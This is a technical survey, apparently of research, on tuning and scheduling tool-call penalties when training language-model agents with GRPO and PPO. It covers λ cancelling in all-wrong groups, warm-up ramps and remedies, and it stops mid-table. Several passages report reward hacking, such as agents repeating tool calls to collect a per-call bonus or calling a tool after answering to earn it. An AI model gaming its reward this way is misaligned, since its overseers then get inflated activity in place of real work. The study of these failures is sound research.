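To avoid setting a length penalty too high, *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) proposes choosing in advance the strongest penalty at which a correct response of average length almost always keeps a non-negative advantage. This test does not catch an oversized λ when the penalty is a fixed amount per call. A correct rollout with the average number of calls receives exactly the average penalty, so it never scores below the group mean, and even λ = 0.5 passes. Keeping λ times the call limit below 1 is a better safeguard because it rules out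 the tie.

### A group with no right answer

Now take four wrong rollouts with 0, 1, 2 and 3 calls. Their rewards are 0, −λ, −2λ and −3λ. The mean is −1.5λ and the standard deviation is 1.118λ. Since λ appears in both the numerator and the denominator of every advantage, it cancels:

| Calls | Reward | Distance from the mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +1.5λ | +1.34 |
| 1 | −λ | +0.5λ | +0.45 |
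| 2 | −2λ | −0.5λ | −0.45 |
| 3 | −3λ | −1.5λ | −1.34 |

λ cancels out, so the advantages are the same for every positive λ, as they are when every answer is correct. The cancelling helps trim needless calls in that case, but it does harm when every answer is wrong, because the group contains no evidence that the calls were needless. The model failed both with and without tools, so the group can only teach it to fail without calling them.

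A small λ therefore gives no protection in such groups. The push on calling is −1.34, which outweighs the +0.98 from the group with one right answer. All-wrong groups are also most common when the model is weakest. If it has a 10% chance of success on every question, 43% of groups of eight will have no correct answer. The share is higher if success still averages 10% but some questions are harder than others. Li and Shi trained a model on a chain of file operations that it initially solved about 8% of the time. They found that 65% of training iterations produced an all-wrong group with no spread in reward.

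A cold start can add to the problem. Zhong, Zhai and colleagues (2026) point out in *RC-GRPO* that supervised training on good transcripts makes a model's rollouts more alike, so more groups contain only correct or only incorrect rollouts. Such groups produce no update without a penalty, but when a penalty is added, any remaining difference in the number of calls determines the whole update.

Li and Shi explain this through the variance of rewards within a group. For a fixed charge per call, their formula becomes

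Var(reward) = Var(correct) + λ² Var(calls) − 2λ Cov(correct, calls)

In the group with one right answer, at λ = 0.05, the three terms are 0.1875, 0.0025 and −0.025, so the spread in calls contributes very little by itself. In the all-wrong group, the first and third terms are zero, so all of the variance comes from the penalty, and GRPO scales the small penalty differences up to unit variance.

They see this as an opportunity because a penalty lets the model learn from failures that would otherwise be wasted. When they penalized only destructive commands in a set of command-line tasks, violations fell from 3.71 to 0.66 per episode with no clear change in the success rate, and the agent took about three times as many productive actions. A penalty on every call also applies to useful calls, and the easiest way for the model to avoid it is to stop calling tools.

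Li and Shi call this the inaction trap. They trained a 30-billion-parameter model to prove theorems with a penalty for failed proof steps and no reward for success, and its success rate fell to essentially zero in all three runs. This set-up is extreme, but a group in which every answer is wrong puts the model in the same position for one update. On airline customer-service tasks, they penalized a model for breaking generic rules, such as confirming before a call. The model avoided violations by not making the risky calls, and its performance collapsed within a few iterations, while a model trained with only the outcome reward improved from 0.09 to 0.50.

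Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, tested directly whether λ cancels, though with a bonus instead of a penalty. Agents performing household tasks in a text game earned a small bonus for predicting what they would observe next. Coefficients of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1 all produced advantages of about the same size in all-wrong groups, and success ended at 1% or lower, compared with 49.5% without the bonus. The experiment is good evidence that λ cancels. But these agents learned to stay where everything was predictable, so it doesn't show how often a penalty on tool calls would lead to the same kind of collapse.

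λ cancels exactly only when the rewards differ solely in the number of calls. If the trainer also gives a format reward of 0.1 and only some of the wrong rollouts earn it, that reward will outweigh a penalty of 0.005 per call. Programs also add a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. In Wang's set-up it was one millionth, so λ would have to be about that small before the constant made much difference. PPO does not normalize rewards within a group of rollouts on the same question, so λ does not cancel in this way, although a call that adds less than λ to the reward still lowers the total.

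### How GRPO can discourage calls without a charge

Subtracting a group mean can turn even a reward for good calls into a penalty. In *Empowering LLM Tool Invocation with Tool-call Reward Model*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to score each call between 0 and 1 on whether it was necessary and well made. They added these scores, with a low weight, to the training signal for correct answers. Since no call can score below zero, one might expect the model to make more calls.

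But when they normalized all the call scores in a group together, the model learned to make fewer calls. Later calls tend to score lower because they build on earlier mistakes. Suppose four rollouts make first calls scoring 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.8, and two of them also make second calls scoring 0.6 and 0.5. The mean is 0.75, and subtracting it leaves the second calls with −0.15 and −0.25, so the update makes them less likely.

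Ma and colleagues fixed this by comparing first calls only with other first calls, second calls with other second calls, and so on. In the example, the second calls would then get +0.05 and −0.05. Across seven question sets, the model averaged 2.72 calls and 42.47% accuracy with the fix, and 2.36 calls and 41.18% accuracy without it. The effect is modest, since the model made only 13% fewer calls without the fix and its tool use did not collapse. The evidence is also slightly unclear because the paper labels the call counts as results from PPO, which does not use groups. Still, it shows that training can discourage tool use without an intentional penalty.

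### How well the remedies work

The next table shows the effect of four possible remedies on the two worked groups and on a third group in which rollouts with 0, 1, 2 and 3 calls are all correct. Each figure is the sum of the advantages of the rollouts that made calls. λ is 0.05 except in the second row.

| Training rule | One right answer | All wrong | All correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed charge, ordinary GRPO | +0.98 | −1.34 | −1.34 |
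| λ exactly zero | +1.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Correctness gate | +1.15 | 0 | −1.34 |
| No division by the standard deviation | +0.40 | −0.075 | −0.075 |
| Discard groups with uniform outcomes | +0.98 | no update | no update |

Setting λ to zero removes the penalty on calls, but the model may still stop making them. In an early *ParaVT* run with no penalty, average tool use fell from 2.5 calls to none by the seventh step. Presumably the calls were doing more harm than good at that stage, so the model learned not to make them.

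A correctness gate fully solves the problem of all-wrong groups, because every wrong answer earns 0. It also helps with the original problem, where a call does not yet raise accuracy enough to offset its penalty. In the opening example, a search under a gate would earn 0.23 × 0.95 = 0.2185 on average, more than the 0.20 for answering directly. But if the model were right 60% of the time alone and 63% with a search, searching would still earn slightly less (0.5985 against 0.60).

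The gate has other problems. At λ = 0.5, the correct rollout in the first group still earns 0, so all four rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the group. In all-correct groups, the penalty still discourages calls at full strength. That is reasonable if the model knows the answers, but what it learns on easy questions may carry over to hard ones, a risk that *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) attributes to aggressive uniform penalties in general. Even with a gate, the largest OTC-PO model that Ye and colleagues trained almost stopped using tools.

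Without the division by the standard deviation, the size of λ matters again. All advantages get smaller, so the figures in that row are best compared with each other. It would take more than five all-wrong groups to undo the effect of the one with a right answer, or 65 at λ = 0.005. Kassenaar and colleagues adopted this change because ordinary GRPO inflated tiny length differences among correct answers. In Wang's household tasks, the same change raised final success from about 1% to 51.6%, slightly above the 49.5% that agents reached without the bonus.

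Removing the division by the standard deviation seems to do little harm. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) compared versions of GRPO on a 1-billion-parameter model in a short test of 80 steps. Dropping the division along with a length correction gave accuracies of 52.9% and 54.4% in two runs, against 52.6% for the standard version. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that removing the division helped when rewards were noisy and close together, and made little difference when they were sparse and exact. *RAGEN-2* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why removing it can help: dividing by a small standard deviation magnifies the noise in the update. But removing the division does not help a call whose gain is below λ, so the search in the opening example still loses 0.02.

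Discarding groups whose answers are all wrong or all correct removes only the effect of the penalty, because these groups contain no information about whether calls improve accuracy. If 40% of groups are mixed and training does not divide by the standard deviation, a λ of 0.05 acts roughly like 0.02, which is less than the early gain of 0.03. The filter has to check correctness rather than total reward, because the penalty makes rewards differ within all-wrong groups, and a filter on total reward would keep them.

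The drawback of dropping all-wrong groups is lost data. When Wang did this and kept the division, the filter removed between 23% and 77% of the samples at each step, and success reached only 39.6%. A trainer can generate new rollouts to replace the discarded ones, but Li and Shi found that this took 5.6 times as many episodes on the chain of file operations.

The remedies also need to be applied early. When Wang removed the division by the standard deviation from a run that had already collapsed and continued training, success stayed at zero. Phasing out the bonus late in training did not help either, but phasing it out before the decline began left success at 40.1%.

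Because dividing by the standard deviation cancels λ in all-wrong groups, a linear warm-up from zero does not introduce the penalty gradually there. λ is zero only at the start. A step later it may be 0.0001, and ordinary GRPO already pushes against calls in those groups as hard as it would at 0.05. A gate or a filter keeps the penalty out of all-wrong groups. To make it grow gradually in them, the trainer has to stop dividing by the standard deviation.

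## Setting up a linear penalty warm-up

A linear warm-up keeps the penalty coefficient at zero for a while, raises it by the same amount at every training step, and then holds it constant. At step t,

λ_t = λ_max × min(1, max(0, t − t₀) / T_w)

where t₀ is the delay, T_w is the length of the ramp in steps, and λ_max is the final value. Until step t₀, calls cost nothing. λ then rises by λ_max / T_w per step, reaches λ_max at step t₀ + T_w and stays there.

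The delay gives the model time to learn to write valid calls and use their results. The ramp limits the damage if the delay is too short. The final value determines which calls the finished model should still make, so the earlier reasoning about break-even gains applies to it. The advice to keep λ times the call limit below 1 also applies.

### A worked example

In this hypothetical example, λ_max = 0.05, t₀ = 50 and T_w = 100. One call adds 0.01 to the chance of a correct answer at the start of training, and this gain rises steadily to 0.20 by step 200. The table compares the warm-up with a constant penalty of 0.05 from step 0. "Net" is the gain minus λ.

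| Step | Gain per call | λ with warm-up | Net with warm-up | Net with constant 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 0 | +0.010 | −0.040 |
| 25 | 0.034 | 0 | +0.034 | −0.016 |
| 50 | 0.058 | 0 | +0.058 | +0.008 |
| 75 | 0.081 | 0.0125 | +0.069 | +0.031 |
| 100 | 0.105 | 0.025 | +0.080 | +0.055 |
| 150 | 0.153 | 0.05 | +0.103 | +0.103 |
| 200 | 0.200 | 0.05 | +0.150 | +0.150 |

A call raises the expected reward at every step with the warm-up, but with the constant penalty it lowers the reward until about step 42, when the gain before the penalty reaches 0.05. The net losses up to that point total 0.84, and later net gains don't cancel them until about step 84. By then, the warm-up has accumulated a net gain of 3.9.

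The table still makes the constant penalty look better than it is, because it assumes that the gain rises at the same rate however rarely the model calls its tools. In practice, the model learns to use tools by using them. If the penalty halves the number of calls and the model therefore learns half as fast, the gain reaches 0.05 at step 84 instead of step 42. If calls fall to a tenth and learning slows in proportion, the gain doesn't reach 0.05 until step 421.

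The warm-up can also fail if the model is slow to start learning. In Search-R1, the reward rose slowly for roughly 100 steps before the model began to search more. If the gain similarly stays at 0.01 until step 100 and then climbs to 0.20 by step 200, the penalty exceeds the gain from step 70 to step 111, and calls lose up to 0.015 in reward. This is much milder than the constant penalty, under which calls lose 0.04 for the first 100 steps and do not break even until step 121. Delaying the ramp by 80 steps instead of 50 would avoid the loss.

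### Choosing the delay, ramp and final value

The most direct way to choose the delay is a pilot run without a penalty. The trainer measures the gain per call about every 20 steps and notes when it passes λ_max. If the gain rises in a roughly straight line, a linear ramp that starts and ends below the gain stays below it throughout, so calls never lose reward as long as the ramp ends after the gain passes λ_max. If the gain rises in bursts, the trainer has to compare the whole ramp with the whole gain curve.

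Tool calls may disappear in the pilot run even without a penalty, as they did in the early *ParaVT* run. In that case, delaying the penalty will not help, and the model needs a cold start, better tools or a temporary bonus for calling them.

Step counts do not transfer well between projects. A model learns more from a step with 1,000 rollouts than from one with 100, and at half the learning rate it may need about twice as many steps to change as much. The schedule should also leave enough training steps at the final value. In a 200-step run, the example schedule leaves only 50 steps at the full penalty of 0.05, and in a 120-step run the penalty never reaches 0.05.

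The ramp can also follow a cosine curve, λ_max × (1 − cos(πx)) / 2, where x is the fraction of the ramp completed, so that it starts and ends more gently. In the example, this would give λ = 0.007 at step 75 instead of 0.0125, the same 0.025 at step 100, and 0.043 at step 125 instead of 0.0375. The lower penalty early in the ramp protects the model a little more while its skill is most in doubt, though a longer delay does much the same.

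A warm-up cannot compensate for a λ_max that is too high. If a tool call on a certain kind of question never adds more than 0.03 to the expected reward, a fixed penalty of 0.05 per call will eventually discourage it, whether the penalty takes full effect at step 1 or step 1,000.

A correctness gate provides some warm-up of its own, because the average penalty grows as the model gets more answers right. If right and wrong rollouts make similar numbers of calls, then at λ = 0.05 the average penalty per call is 0.005 when the model is right 10% of the time and 0.025 when it is right 50% of the time. The gate provides little warm-up on questions that the model can already answer without tools.

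Even with a gate, λ still cancels in ordinary GRPO when every answer in a group is correct, so the ramp has no gradual effect there. Instead of dropping the division by the standard deviation, the trainer can apply λ after it:

A = A_correct − λ_t × z

Here A_correct is the usual advantage calculated from correctness alone, and z is the number of calls, standardized among the correct rollouts in the group and set to 0 for wrong ones. Hashemi and colleagues put their cost term in the same position, but without a gate or a ramp. λ then scales the penalty in every group, but it is no longer the reward lost per call, so a value chosen from break-even gains does not carry over.

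### What to check before raising λ

The total reward is a poor measure of progress during the ramp because it falls as λ rises, even if the model does not change. With a gated penalty, a model that is right half the time and makes three calls per rollout loses 0.075 of reward as λ goes from 0 to 0.05. Accuracy and the number of calls therefore need separate plots.

The most useful quantity to track is the accuracy gained per tool call. To estimate it, the trainer tests the current model on held-out questions with and without tools, then divides the difference in accuracy by the average number of calls per question. If the model gets 48% right with tools and 36% without, and makes 1.5 calls per question, the gain is 0.12 / 1.5 = 0.08 per call, which seems well above a λ of 0.05.

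With 500 questions, though, the 95% interval for that difference is roughly 6 points either way, so the gain per call could be from 0.04 to 0.12. With 2,000 questions, the range narrows to about 0.06 to 0.10. Using the same questions for both tests makes the true error somewhat smaller. The gain per call is also an average, so the first search may provide nearly all of the benefit and the third none. In that case, a penalty can usefully remove the third search.

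The trainer should also check how many calls fail. In *Learn the Ropes, Then Trust the Wins* (2025), Qin, Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B to solve mathematics problems with Python. They report that early calls were unhelpful because of missing imports, undefined variables, bad indentation and programs that never printed their result. While such errors are common, a low gain per call is weak evidence of how useful the tool will be later, and it is too early to start penalizing calls.

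A third check is how many groups still contain both rollouts with a call and rollouts without one. If that number and accuracy both drop soon after the ramp begins, the trainer can freeze λ or return it to zero. Saving a copy of the model just before step t₀ is worthwhile because a collapsed model may not recover when the cause is removed, as Wang found with the prediction bonus.

### A ramp, a switch or a trigger

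The simplest alternative to a ramp is a sudden switch from 0 to λ_max. For a fair comparison, the switch happens at the middle of the ramp (step 100 in the example), so that both schedules have applied the same total penalty by step 150.

If the gain rises steadily, the switch does no harm. A call gains 0.105 at step 100, about twice the new penalty, and even a switch at step 50 would leave a small net gain. If the gain stays at 0.01 until step 100 and then rises, calls lose reward for 21 steps under the switch, by at most 0.04, and for 41 steps under the ramp, by at most 0.015. Summed over those steps, the losses are 0.42 for the switch and 0.31 for the ramp. The ramp does slightly better, but most of the protection under either schedule comes from having no penalty at the beginning.

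The ramp more clearly helps a trainer catch problems early. Ten steps in, λ is only 0.005, so a trainer who evaluates the model every ten or twenty steps can notice a problem while the penalty is still small. Ten steps after a switch, the model has already had ten updates at full strength.

Switching the penalty on all at once can cause another problem in PPO, which compares each rollout's reward with a learned prediction. If the penalty jumps to 0.05 per call, a correct rollout with three calls receives 0.15 less than predicted. Nearly all tool use then scores below the predictions until they adjust. With the ramp, the same rollout's reward falls by only another 0.0015 per step. GRPO doesn't have this delay because it calculates a new average reward for each group.

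Both schedules require guessing when the model will be ready. A trigger instead raises λ based on the model's measured progress, for example once accuracy on held-out questions passes 40%. But accuracy can rise for reasons unrelated to tools, such as better formatting or fewer wasted words, so the penalty could begin while tool calls still barely help. If the rule also lowers λ whenever accuracy falls back, the penalty may rise and fall repeatedly, since each increase can cause the drop in accuracy that reverses it.

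The gain per call would make a better trigger than accuracy. One possible rule is

λ_t = min(λ_max, half the measured gain per call)

In the example with a steady rise, λ would start at 0.005 and reach 0.05 at step 95, 55 steps sooner than with the linear ramp. In the example with a late rise, λ would stay at 0.005 until step 100 and reach 0.05 at step 147. On average, a call would keep at least half its value throughout. This rule follows from the break-even argument, but no experiment supports it. It also requires regular tests without tools and some smoothing of noisy measurements. A model that has almost stopped calling tools needs an exception, because dividing by a number close to zero gives a meaningless gain.

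A linear ramp is easier for a first run, since it needs only three numbers and behaves the same way each time. If the trainer already measures the gain to decide when to freeze λ, the trigger requires little extra work.

### Training without the penalty first

Trainers have phased in penalties on response length for similar reasons. Moonshot AI's January 2025 report on its reasoning model Kimi k1.5 describes a length penalty that favored the shorter of several correct answers to the same question. In preliminary experiments, the penalty could slow early training, so Moonshot began without it and then applied it at a constant strength for the rest of the run. The report calls this a gradual warm-up, but in the terms used here it is a delay followed by a switch.

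The best evidence for separating the phases comes from the two-stage training in *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning*. The first stage rewarded accurate tool use, such as zooming in on the right region or turning a rotated page upright. A comparison model received these rewards and the reward for correct answers together from the start.

| Test | Correct answers only | Both rewards together | Tools first, then answers |
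|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated and flipped documents | 62.6 | 58.1 | 77.3 |
| Shrunken infographics | 60.2 | 55.7 | 71.0 |
| Small details in large images (VisualProbe) | 41.9 | 41.4 | 46.5 |
| Questions about charts (ChartQA-Pro) | 37.6 | 35.9 | 38.8 |
| Questions about tables (TableVQA) | 70.6 | 70.5 | 70.2 |

The two-stage model beat the model with combined rewards on 9 of 11 tests and trailed by at most 0.3 points on the other two. On all four tests in the table where the two stages helped, combining the rewards was worse than leaving out the tool reward. The paper suggests that rewarding answers from the start made the model more likely to reason in text than to learn to use the tools.

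This supports teaching tool use before adding a goal that competes with it. It also shows that an abrupt change of reward need not disrupt training. But the two-stage model trained for 200 steps per stage, so some of its lead may come from extra training if the comparison model trained for only 200 in total. In addition, the competing goal was accuracy, which puts a different kind of pressure on the model than a tool-call penalty does. The first stage also required annotated regions, orientations and coordinates, which a trainer with only questions and answers would not have.

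### When zero is still too high

When Qin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B without any reward or penalty for calls, its failed programs counted against it, and it soon gave up on Python and reasoned in text. They responded with a bonus:

bonus = μ × min(1, 0.1 × number of valid calls)

The factor μ falls from 1 to 0 along a cosine curve over the first 200 steps. Their reward is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, a gap of 2. On the scale used here, where the gap is 1, the bonus is initially equivalent to λ = −0.05 per call, for up to ten calls. This is the same size as the penalty in the worked example but has the opposite sign.

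Without a bonus for tool calls, the number of calls dropped quickly. With a constant bonus, the model learned to use Python but then made so many calls that it ran out of space before giving its answer, and accuracy fell. With the fading bonus, it kept using Python and its accuracy did not fall. The timing of a reward for tool calls can therefore matter as much as its presence, at least in one model with one tool.

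The other results are more mixed. The full method also retrains the model on its own past successes. Adding the fading bonus to this retraining raised scores on the AIME mathematics competition in all eight comparisons, by 0.5 to 5.0 points. But on household tasks in a text game, it lowered the success rate of a 7-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO from 90.6% to 85.2%. Qin and colleagues recommend fading the bonus over 100 to 200 steps, or longer if the tool is hard to master, and almost immediately if the model already uses the tool well.

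A model can also keep making many tool calls after a temporary bonus ends. On search questions like those in Search-R1, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with such a bonus averaged about 14.5 calls per question, although the bonus had faded to zero after 200 of the 300 planned steps. Its average accuracy was 40.7%, only about two points above Search-R1's 38.5%. In the OTC-PO experiments, models of the same size trained without a penalty made fewer than four searches per question.

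A trainer could therefore raise λ from −0.05 at the start to 0 at step 200 and +0.05 by step 300. The early bonus would keep tool calls in the rollouts, and the later penalty would remove the ones that add nothing. Nobody in these projects tried this combination, and the bonus could also encourage useless calls. In *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning*, a model rewarded for both tool use and correct answers often answered first and called a tool afterwards, which earned the bonus but could not have helped with the answer.

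### Rewarding breadth first and selectivity later

Chroma (2026), a company that makes search databases, used a related schedule for Context-1, a search agent with 20 billion parameters. Context-1 returns a set of documents for another model to read. Its reward includes a score that combines recall, the share of relevant documents it returns, with precision, the share of returned documents that are relevant. The standard formula for such a score is

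F = (1 + w) × precision × recall / (w × precision + recall)

where w is the weight on recall relative to precision. Chroma started with w = 16 and lowered it to 4 between passes through the training data.

Suppose, for example, that one set of documents has a recall of 0.9 and a precision of 0.3, and a more selective set has a recall of 0.7 and a precision of 0.8. Early in training, when w = 16, the broad set scores higher, at 0.81 against 0.71. Later, when w = 4, the selective set scores higher, at 0.72 against 0.64. The early reward encourages the agent to find everything it can, and the later one penalizes irrelevant documents more heavily, as a rising λ does with needless calls.

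Chroma's agent receives credit for every relevant document it finds, including those it later discards. Chroma also reports that without this credit, training could produce an overly conservative agent that stopped after one or two broad searches. This is another reason to make sure exploration is rewarded early in training, although the report gives no figures for the effect.

There is also a penalty for long searches, but its formula does not change during training. It rises with the number of turns in a rollout, from 0 at 64 turns to 0.5 at 128. On tasks that the original model could complete, the trained agent averaged only 5.2 turns, so the penalty can rarely have applied. An agent that runs several searches at once can reduce waiting time without reducing fees. Average turns fell from 6.7 to 5.2 over training, but calls per turn rose from 1.52 to 2.56, so the total rose from about 10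 calls to 13.

Chroma's agent found the final answer in 80% of tasks, up from 54%, but it is unclear how much the schedule contributed because Chroma also moved from easier to harder questions during the same training and did not report a run with w held constant.

### Whether to lower the penalty again at the end

With a warm-up, the penalty is highest at the end of training. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *My FAULT*, did the opposite with a penalty for mistakes. Their agent reviews each finished attempt and lists its errors, such as searching the same place twice. A separate calculation sets the penalty for each type of error according to how strongly it is associated with failure.

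The strength of this penalty stays constant at first, then triples in five of the six set-ups, and finally falls along a cosine curve to zero at the last of 160 updates. For search questions, where a correct answer is worth 1, the strength starts at 0.2 and peaks at 0.6.

On household tasks, the agent trained with this schedule succeeded 91.0% of the time, compared with 79.1% for a version trained with a constant penalty. The difference is 16 of 134 tasks, which is large for a test of this size. But each figure comes from a single training run, and Zhu and colleagues caution that the two runs are not matched controls, because the full-schedule run comes from a later series. Even with matched runs, this comparison could not separate the effect of the low start from that of the fade at the end.

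The results were less favorable on search questions, where the 4-billion-parameter model averaged 43.8%, compared with 45.7% for ordinary GRPO from the same starting point. Zhu and colleagues connect this with the four-step limit on searches, which left little room for detailed feedback. The schedule may also have had less effect there because search was the only one of their three task types where they divided by the standard deviation, which should largely cancel the penalty's strength in groups with uniform outcomes.

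Fading the penalty out makes more sense for mistakes than for needless calls. A mistake lowers the chance of success, so the outcome reward still discourages it after the penalty is gone. A needless call usually doesn't lower that chance, so overuse could return once λ is back at zero. In *My FAULT*, attempts did stay shorter as the penalty faded. Over the final ten updates, when the penalty was close to zero, the agent averaged 12 steps per household task, compared with about 22 for ordinary GRPO. But some of that difference reflects the agent's higher success rate, since failed attempts run on to the 30-step limit. For a tool-call penalty, it seems safer to hold λ at λ_max until training ends.

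### The missing comparison

None of these projects compared a linear warm-up of a tool-call penalty with a constant penalty or a sudden switch while keeping everything else the same. The case for a linear warm-up rests on the calculations above and on experiments with other rewards. This evidence is stronger for getting the model to use its tools early than for any particular ramp shape.

A trainer could test this with three versions of one run: λ = 0.05 from step 0, a switch to 0.05 at step 100, and a ramp from step 50 to step 150. All three should start from the same model and use the same questions, gate and number of steps. Each needs several random seeds, because differences between otherwise identical runs can be as large as the effect of the schedule. The trainer would then compare accuracy, calls per question, and how many runs stopped using tools.

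Based on the calculations, the constant penalty should do worst, and the switch and the ramp should be hard to tell apart if the model learns to use its tools early. A model that learns late would be a better test of the ramp. If the budget allows only two versions, comparing the constant penalty with the switch would at least show whether delaying the penalty helps.

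## What experiments show about penalties that are too strong or too early

Experiments on small and mid-sized models give good evidence that a strong enough penalty can remove useful tool calls at any point in training. The case for a warm-up also depends on timing. It assumes that a penalty a trained model could tolerate does lasting harm to a model still learning to use its tools. This assumption is supported mostly by argument and by one direct comparison, while some indirect evidence supports it and some counts against it.

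### When a call costs more than it gains

The cleanest sweep of penalty strength comes from Srinivasan's *Learning When to Use Tools*, a Stanford student project that did not use a language model. Srinivasan used PPO to train a network of about 6,000 parameters in a simulated environment where each task requires arithmetic, looking up a fact, or both. At each step, the agent can think, use a calculator, look something up or answer. Without the right tools, its answers are correct about 90% of the time on easy tasks, 50% on medium ones and 10% on hard ones. With the right tools, they are almost always correct.

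Because Srinivasan set these rates by hand, the break-even rule gives definite predictions. About 30% of tasks need both tools, so an agent that always makes the calls it needs averages 1.3 per task. Each step also lowers the reward by 0.01. At λ = 0.3, using one tool on a medium task lowers the reward by 0.31 and raises the chance of success by 0.5, so the agent should use it. Using two tools lowers the reward by 0.62 for the same gain, so the agent should guess instead. It should average 0.7 calls on medium tasks. The table shows the average number of calls Srinivasan measured over three runs, with the prediction in brackets.

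| λ | Calls, easy | Calls, medium | Calls, hard | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.27 (1.3) | 1.30 (1.3) | 1.29 (1.3) | 99.8% |
| 0.05 | 0.54 (0.7) | 1.30 (1.3) | 1.29 (1.3) | 98.2% |
| 0.10 | 0 (0) | 1.29 (1.3) | 1.29 (1.3) | 97.5% |
| 0.20 | 0 (0) | 1.28 (1.3) | 1.29 (1.3) | 97.3% |
| 0.30 | 0 (0) | 0.71 (0.7) | 1.16 (1.3) | 92.5% |
| 0.50 | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 0.68 (0.7) | 72.7% |
| 1.00 | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 53.5% |

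The rule predicts the results closely. Up to λ = 0.2, the penalty mostly removes calls on easy tasks, and accuracy barely falls. Above 0.2, it removes calls the agent needs, starting with tasks that require two calls.

Srinivasan reports the best balance between accuracy and number of tool calls at λ = 0.10, but this result is almost guaranteed because the score used to judge the agents also subtracts 0.1 per call. In a simpler version of the environment, where every task needed exactly one correct call, agents behaved the same under every penalty up to 0.5. The strength of a penalty matters most when tools help more on some tasks than on others.

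The project also tested a reward that added 0.1 for each call to a suitable tool. The agent learned to repeat such calls for the bonus, averaging 8.1 calls per task. With only the outcome reward, it averaged 1.32 calls and was slightly more accurate.

### Strong penalties on language models

In language models, too, the losses are greatest on questions that need several calls. *Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning with On-Policy Intrinsic Knowledge Boundary Enhancement* (Chen, Zong and colleagues, 2026) compares ordinary GRPO training with the gated OTC-PO penalty on three sets of questions that usually take one search and four sets that require combining facts.

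| Model and questions | Accuracy: GRPO → OTC-PO | Searches: GRPO → OTC-PO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, one search | 55.0% → 54.9% | 1.41 → 1.02 |
| Qwen3-4B, combining facts | 45.4% → 41.3% | 3.16 → 2.06 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, one search | 54.0% → 53.9% | 1.05 → 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, combining facts | 43.2% → 40.7% | 3.77 → 1.56 |

The same penalty does not lower scores on the simpler questions, but it lowers them by 2.5 to 4.1 points on the others. Chen and colleagues were comparing OTC-PO with their own method, so they had less reason to tune it well. But Ye and colleagues found similar drops with a model of the same size.

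Chen and colleagues' method, AKBE (agentic knowledge boundary enhancement), does not change the reward. For each training question, the model makes some attempts with tools and some without. If any tool-free attempts succeed, one of them becomes the target. If only attempts with tools succeed, the target is the successful attempt with the fewest calls. An extra loss term trains the model to imitate the target.

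Chen and colleagues varied the weight on this term from 0.05 to 1.0, using Qwen3-4B on the questions that require combining facts. Weights from 0.05 to 0.2 gave higher accuracy than plain GRPO, but accuracy fell sharply above 0.2. They attribute the fall to the model making fewer useful calls. The sweep alone doesn't show that this was the cause, because the model made fewer calls at every weight, including those that improved accuracy. A heavy imitation term could also harm training in other ways. The weight applies to a loss and not to each call, so the 0.2 threshold can't be used to choose λ.

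Another test gives better evidence that making fewer tool calls lowered accuracy. When Chen and colleagues removed the targets that used tools and kept only the tool-free ones, calls fell from 2.60 to 2.15 per question and accuracy fell from 46.9% to 43.6%, below the 45.4% of plain GRPO. The model evidently needed some examples in which calling a tool was the right choice.

Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SAAS*, trained one search model with a fixed penalty per search and another with only the outcome reward. The penalized model made far fewer searches and was less accurate, and its training collapsed around step 250. Early inexperience alone does not easily explain a collapse this late, so delaying the penalty might only have postponed it. *Learning When Not to Act* also found that accuracy fell when its penalty was too large.

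A penalty that grows too large can do harm even when it is raised gradually. *Thinking Fast and Right* (2025) trained models with a length penalty that rises while accuracy is above a target and falls when accuracy is below it. With the target set too low, at 50%, the penalty kept growing until answers became so short that the model collapsed. As a rule of thumb, the paper recommends settings that let the penalty return to zero within about ten steps of a drop in accuracy. A trainer could apply the same rule to a tool-call penalty.

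### Rewarding efficiency alone

*ASTRA* (2026), a system for training tool-using agents, provides a more extreme test. It trains Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B on jobs made up of several sub-tasks. Recall is the share of sub-tasks solved, and precision is the number solved divided by the number of tool calls. The normal reward is F1, which is Chroma's score with recall and precision weighted equally (w = 1). If a job has n sub-tasks and the agent solves s of them with c calls, F1 equals 2s / (n + c). The table shows the rewards for four possible rollouts on a job with four sub-tasks.

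| Rollout | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves 1 with 1 call | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Solves 4 with 4 calls | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Solves 4 with 5 calls | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Solves 4 with 12 calls | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

The ablation changed only the reward. With recall alone, extra calls carried no penalty, and the number of turns rose sharply until training collapsed. With precision alone, the number of turns fell sharply, the agent became overly conservative, and training later collapsed too. With F1, training remained stable. *ASTRA* reports these results as training curves, which show stability more clearly than how much accuracy was lost under each reward.

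Rewarding precision alone makes an agent conservative because it already has the maximum reward after solving one sub-task with one call. If each call solves at most one sub-task, another call can only keep the reward the same or lower it. With F1, another call raises the expected reward if its chance of solving a sub-task exceeds s / (n + c). After two successful calls (s = c = 2) on a job with four sub-tasks (n = 4), that threshold is one in three. Before the agent has solved anything, the threshold is zero, and failed calls do not lower the reward.

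F1 penalizes unnecessary calls fairly strongly. In the table, an unnecessary fifth call lowers the reward by 0.11, more than twice the penalty at λ = 0.05. F1 works because solving another sub-task raises the reward by more than that. Precision alone removes that reward, so this experiment tests a missing incentive to complete the task as much as a strong penalty. ASTRA's models had a cold start, so the experiment also suggests that a cold start gives limited protection.

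### The same penalty, earlier or later

Tang and colleagues ran the one direct test of when a penalty should begin. In their full method, they first trained Qwen2.5-3B to search with a reward for answer quality alone. Once accuracy on validation questions stopped improving, they added a penalty for searches the model seemed not to need, and applied it only to fully correct answers. In a second version, they used the same penalty from the start.

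| Training | Average accuracy on seven question sets | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty from the start | 40.9% | 0.95 |
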